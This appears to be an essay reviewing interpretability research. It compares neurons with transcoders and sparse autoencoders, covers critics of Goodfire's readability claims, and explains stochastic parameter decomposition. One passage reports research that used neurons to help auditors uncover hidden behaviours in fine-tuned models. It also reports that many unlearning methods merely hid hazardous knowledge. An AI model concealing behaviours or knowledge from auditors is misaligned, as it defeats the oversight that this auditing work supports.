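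Transcoders were clearly better at specific phrases. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Transcoders also reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. But once the researchers had trained a small linear correction, substituting the neurons' output into the model changed its predictions less than substituting the transcoders' output. Some of the transcoders' extra accuracy evidently has no effect on the model's behavior. Neurons did badly in early layers and at weak activations, where they often respond to several unrelated things.

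Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In their companion post, they used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

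### The replies to Cammarata

Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the essay's first critics, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. His complaint was fair in October, but the companion study, which appeared in November, partly answers it.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. His number and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone could know what nearly every neuron detects and still have no idea how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a plan or a lie. Nanda found the work interesting, but it didn't change his views much, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks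 it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata said that some readers had read too much into his claims and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

inneratom-ai (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noting that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For comparison, Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token, though it imitated the model much less accurately.

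Goodfire had also left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert's neurons are included. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. These findings mean that a full explanation of one prediction has more parts in a larger model, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check the whole computation. They don't show that individual neurons are unreadable. The team plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

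Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate problems in untested situations. A rare mode like the one for tornadoes barely affects an average over ordinary text, but it could be what an auditor needs to find. testingthewaters also regrets that nobody outside the labs can check whether the techniques work on the labs' secret models, though some of the techniques probably do.

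Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because the claim that models are readable makes its product more attractive, and Cammarata's work had already caught Sam Altman's attention during the talks that The Information reported. But Goodfire had also invested in SAEs, and the essay makes them look less necessary. The commercial interest is a reason for caution about the 90% figure, which comes from Goodfire's own audit and depends on judgement. It matters less for the claim that small sets of neurons can explain some behaviours, because Arora and colleagues and researchers at Anthropic, which had spent years on SAEs, reached the same conclusion independently.

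### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, the fixed numbers set by training, rather than its activations. Each part carries out one piece of the computation. OpenAI's weight-sparse models also focus on weights but require training a new model, while parameter decomposition works on an existing one.

Poor reconstruction was one reason to look for an alternative. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that inserting an SAE at a single layer typically made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. He argued that reporting the damage on a linear scale, as papers did, hid this. On that scale, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, though it is much worse because the last improvements are the hardest to get. Tracing a circuit means inserting SAEs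 at many layers, which could do still more damage. Gao basically agreed, but wanted researchers to judge SAEs on how well their features could be explained too.

In parameter decomposition, the parts have to add up to the original weights. For a table of weights W, the version called stochastic parameter decomposition looks for

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ

where each part is as simple as a table can be, reading one direction and writing one direction. For each input, a small extra network estimates how important each part is, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every part by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It also penalises importance, so that as few parts as possible count as necessary.

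Suppose one part helps to recall state capitals and another closes brackets. On a question about Texas, the bracket part should have an importance near 0, so the software can shrink it by any amount without changing the answer. The capital part should have an importance near 1, so the software can barely shrink it. If a part had an importance of 0.4, multiplying it by any number from 0.4 to 1 would have to leave the answer unchanged.

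The method is attractive because its parts describe what the model does and not just what it represents. The parts add up to the model's actual weights, so there is no large error term that could contain missed mechanisms. Researchers can apply the method to MLP blocks and to attention, where Anthropic's attribution graphs were weakest.

The 2025 results come from small networks. The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including one that stored features in superposition and one that spread a function over several layers. But it needed too much compute for larger models and was very sensitive to its settings. The stochastic version was more robust and handled somewhat larger networks. SAEs were at about the same stage before 2023. Success on toy networks is only weak evidence that a method will work on large ones, since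 dictionary learning also looked cleanest in small models.

Few people have worked on parameter decomposition. The three papers on splitting weights in *Reverse engineering* have six authors in total, and Bushnaq and Sharkey are on all three. Anthropic's circuit tracing papers had 27. Sharkey had also written one of the early outside reports that helped to focus the field on SAEs. These counts don't show whether parameter decomposition would have done better with more people. But it is the clearest case of an alternative that may have had too few researchers because the field concentrated on one method, since unlike neurons and probes it needs serious engineering of its own.

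### The case for concentrating

The revival of research on neurons depended heavily on tools from the dictionary projects. Shabalin and Piotrowski could compare 13 transcoders because other people had trained and published them. Arora and colleagues used published SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope as baselines, and their attribution method freezes attention much as Anthropic's graphs do. Shone and Dunlap read neurons with Anthropic's Jacobian lens. If the field had divided its effort among ten methods, it might not have produced any of these tools in a form that a two-person team could use.

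Goodfire's study used AI agents to describe neurons, and agents of that quality did not exist in 2023. A lab that had focused on neurons then would have had to rely on the tools that found 1.7% of them interpretable. The architectures also differed, and if Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, some of the older networks were themselves harder to interpret.

The teams kept trying other things. Anthropic's regular updates reported many small projects, and in 2024 the team had separate groups for attention and circuits. But most of the side projects in those updates were refinements of dictionary learning, such as remedies for dead features and new penalties, so they are weak evidence that the team explored a wide range of methods.

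Scaling up also exposed problems that small experiments had missed, such as the large share of dead features in the Sonnet dictionaries and the compute needed to cover rare concepts. Without those projects, people might still be arguing that SAEs would work if they were big enough.

That argument applies better to the size of the dictionaries than to the years spent refining them. Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes needed only a 9-billion-parameter model, and the main comparison between neurons and SAEs used an 8-billion-parameter one. Outside researchers could run models of that size by 2024. Once they had published SAEs to compare against, they could run the neuron experiment without a new dictionary. It required only a different choice of which numbers to call neurons and a better way of estimating their influence.
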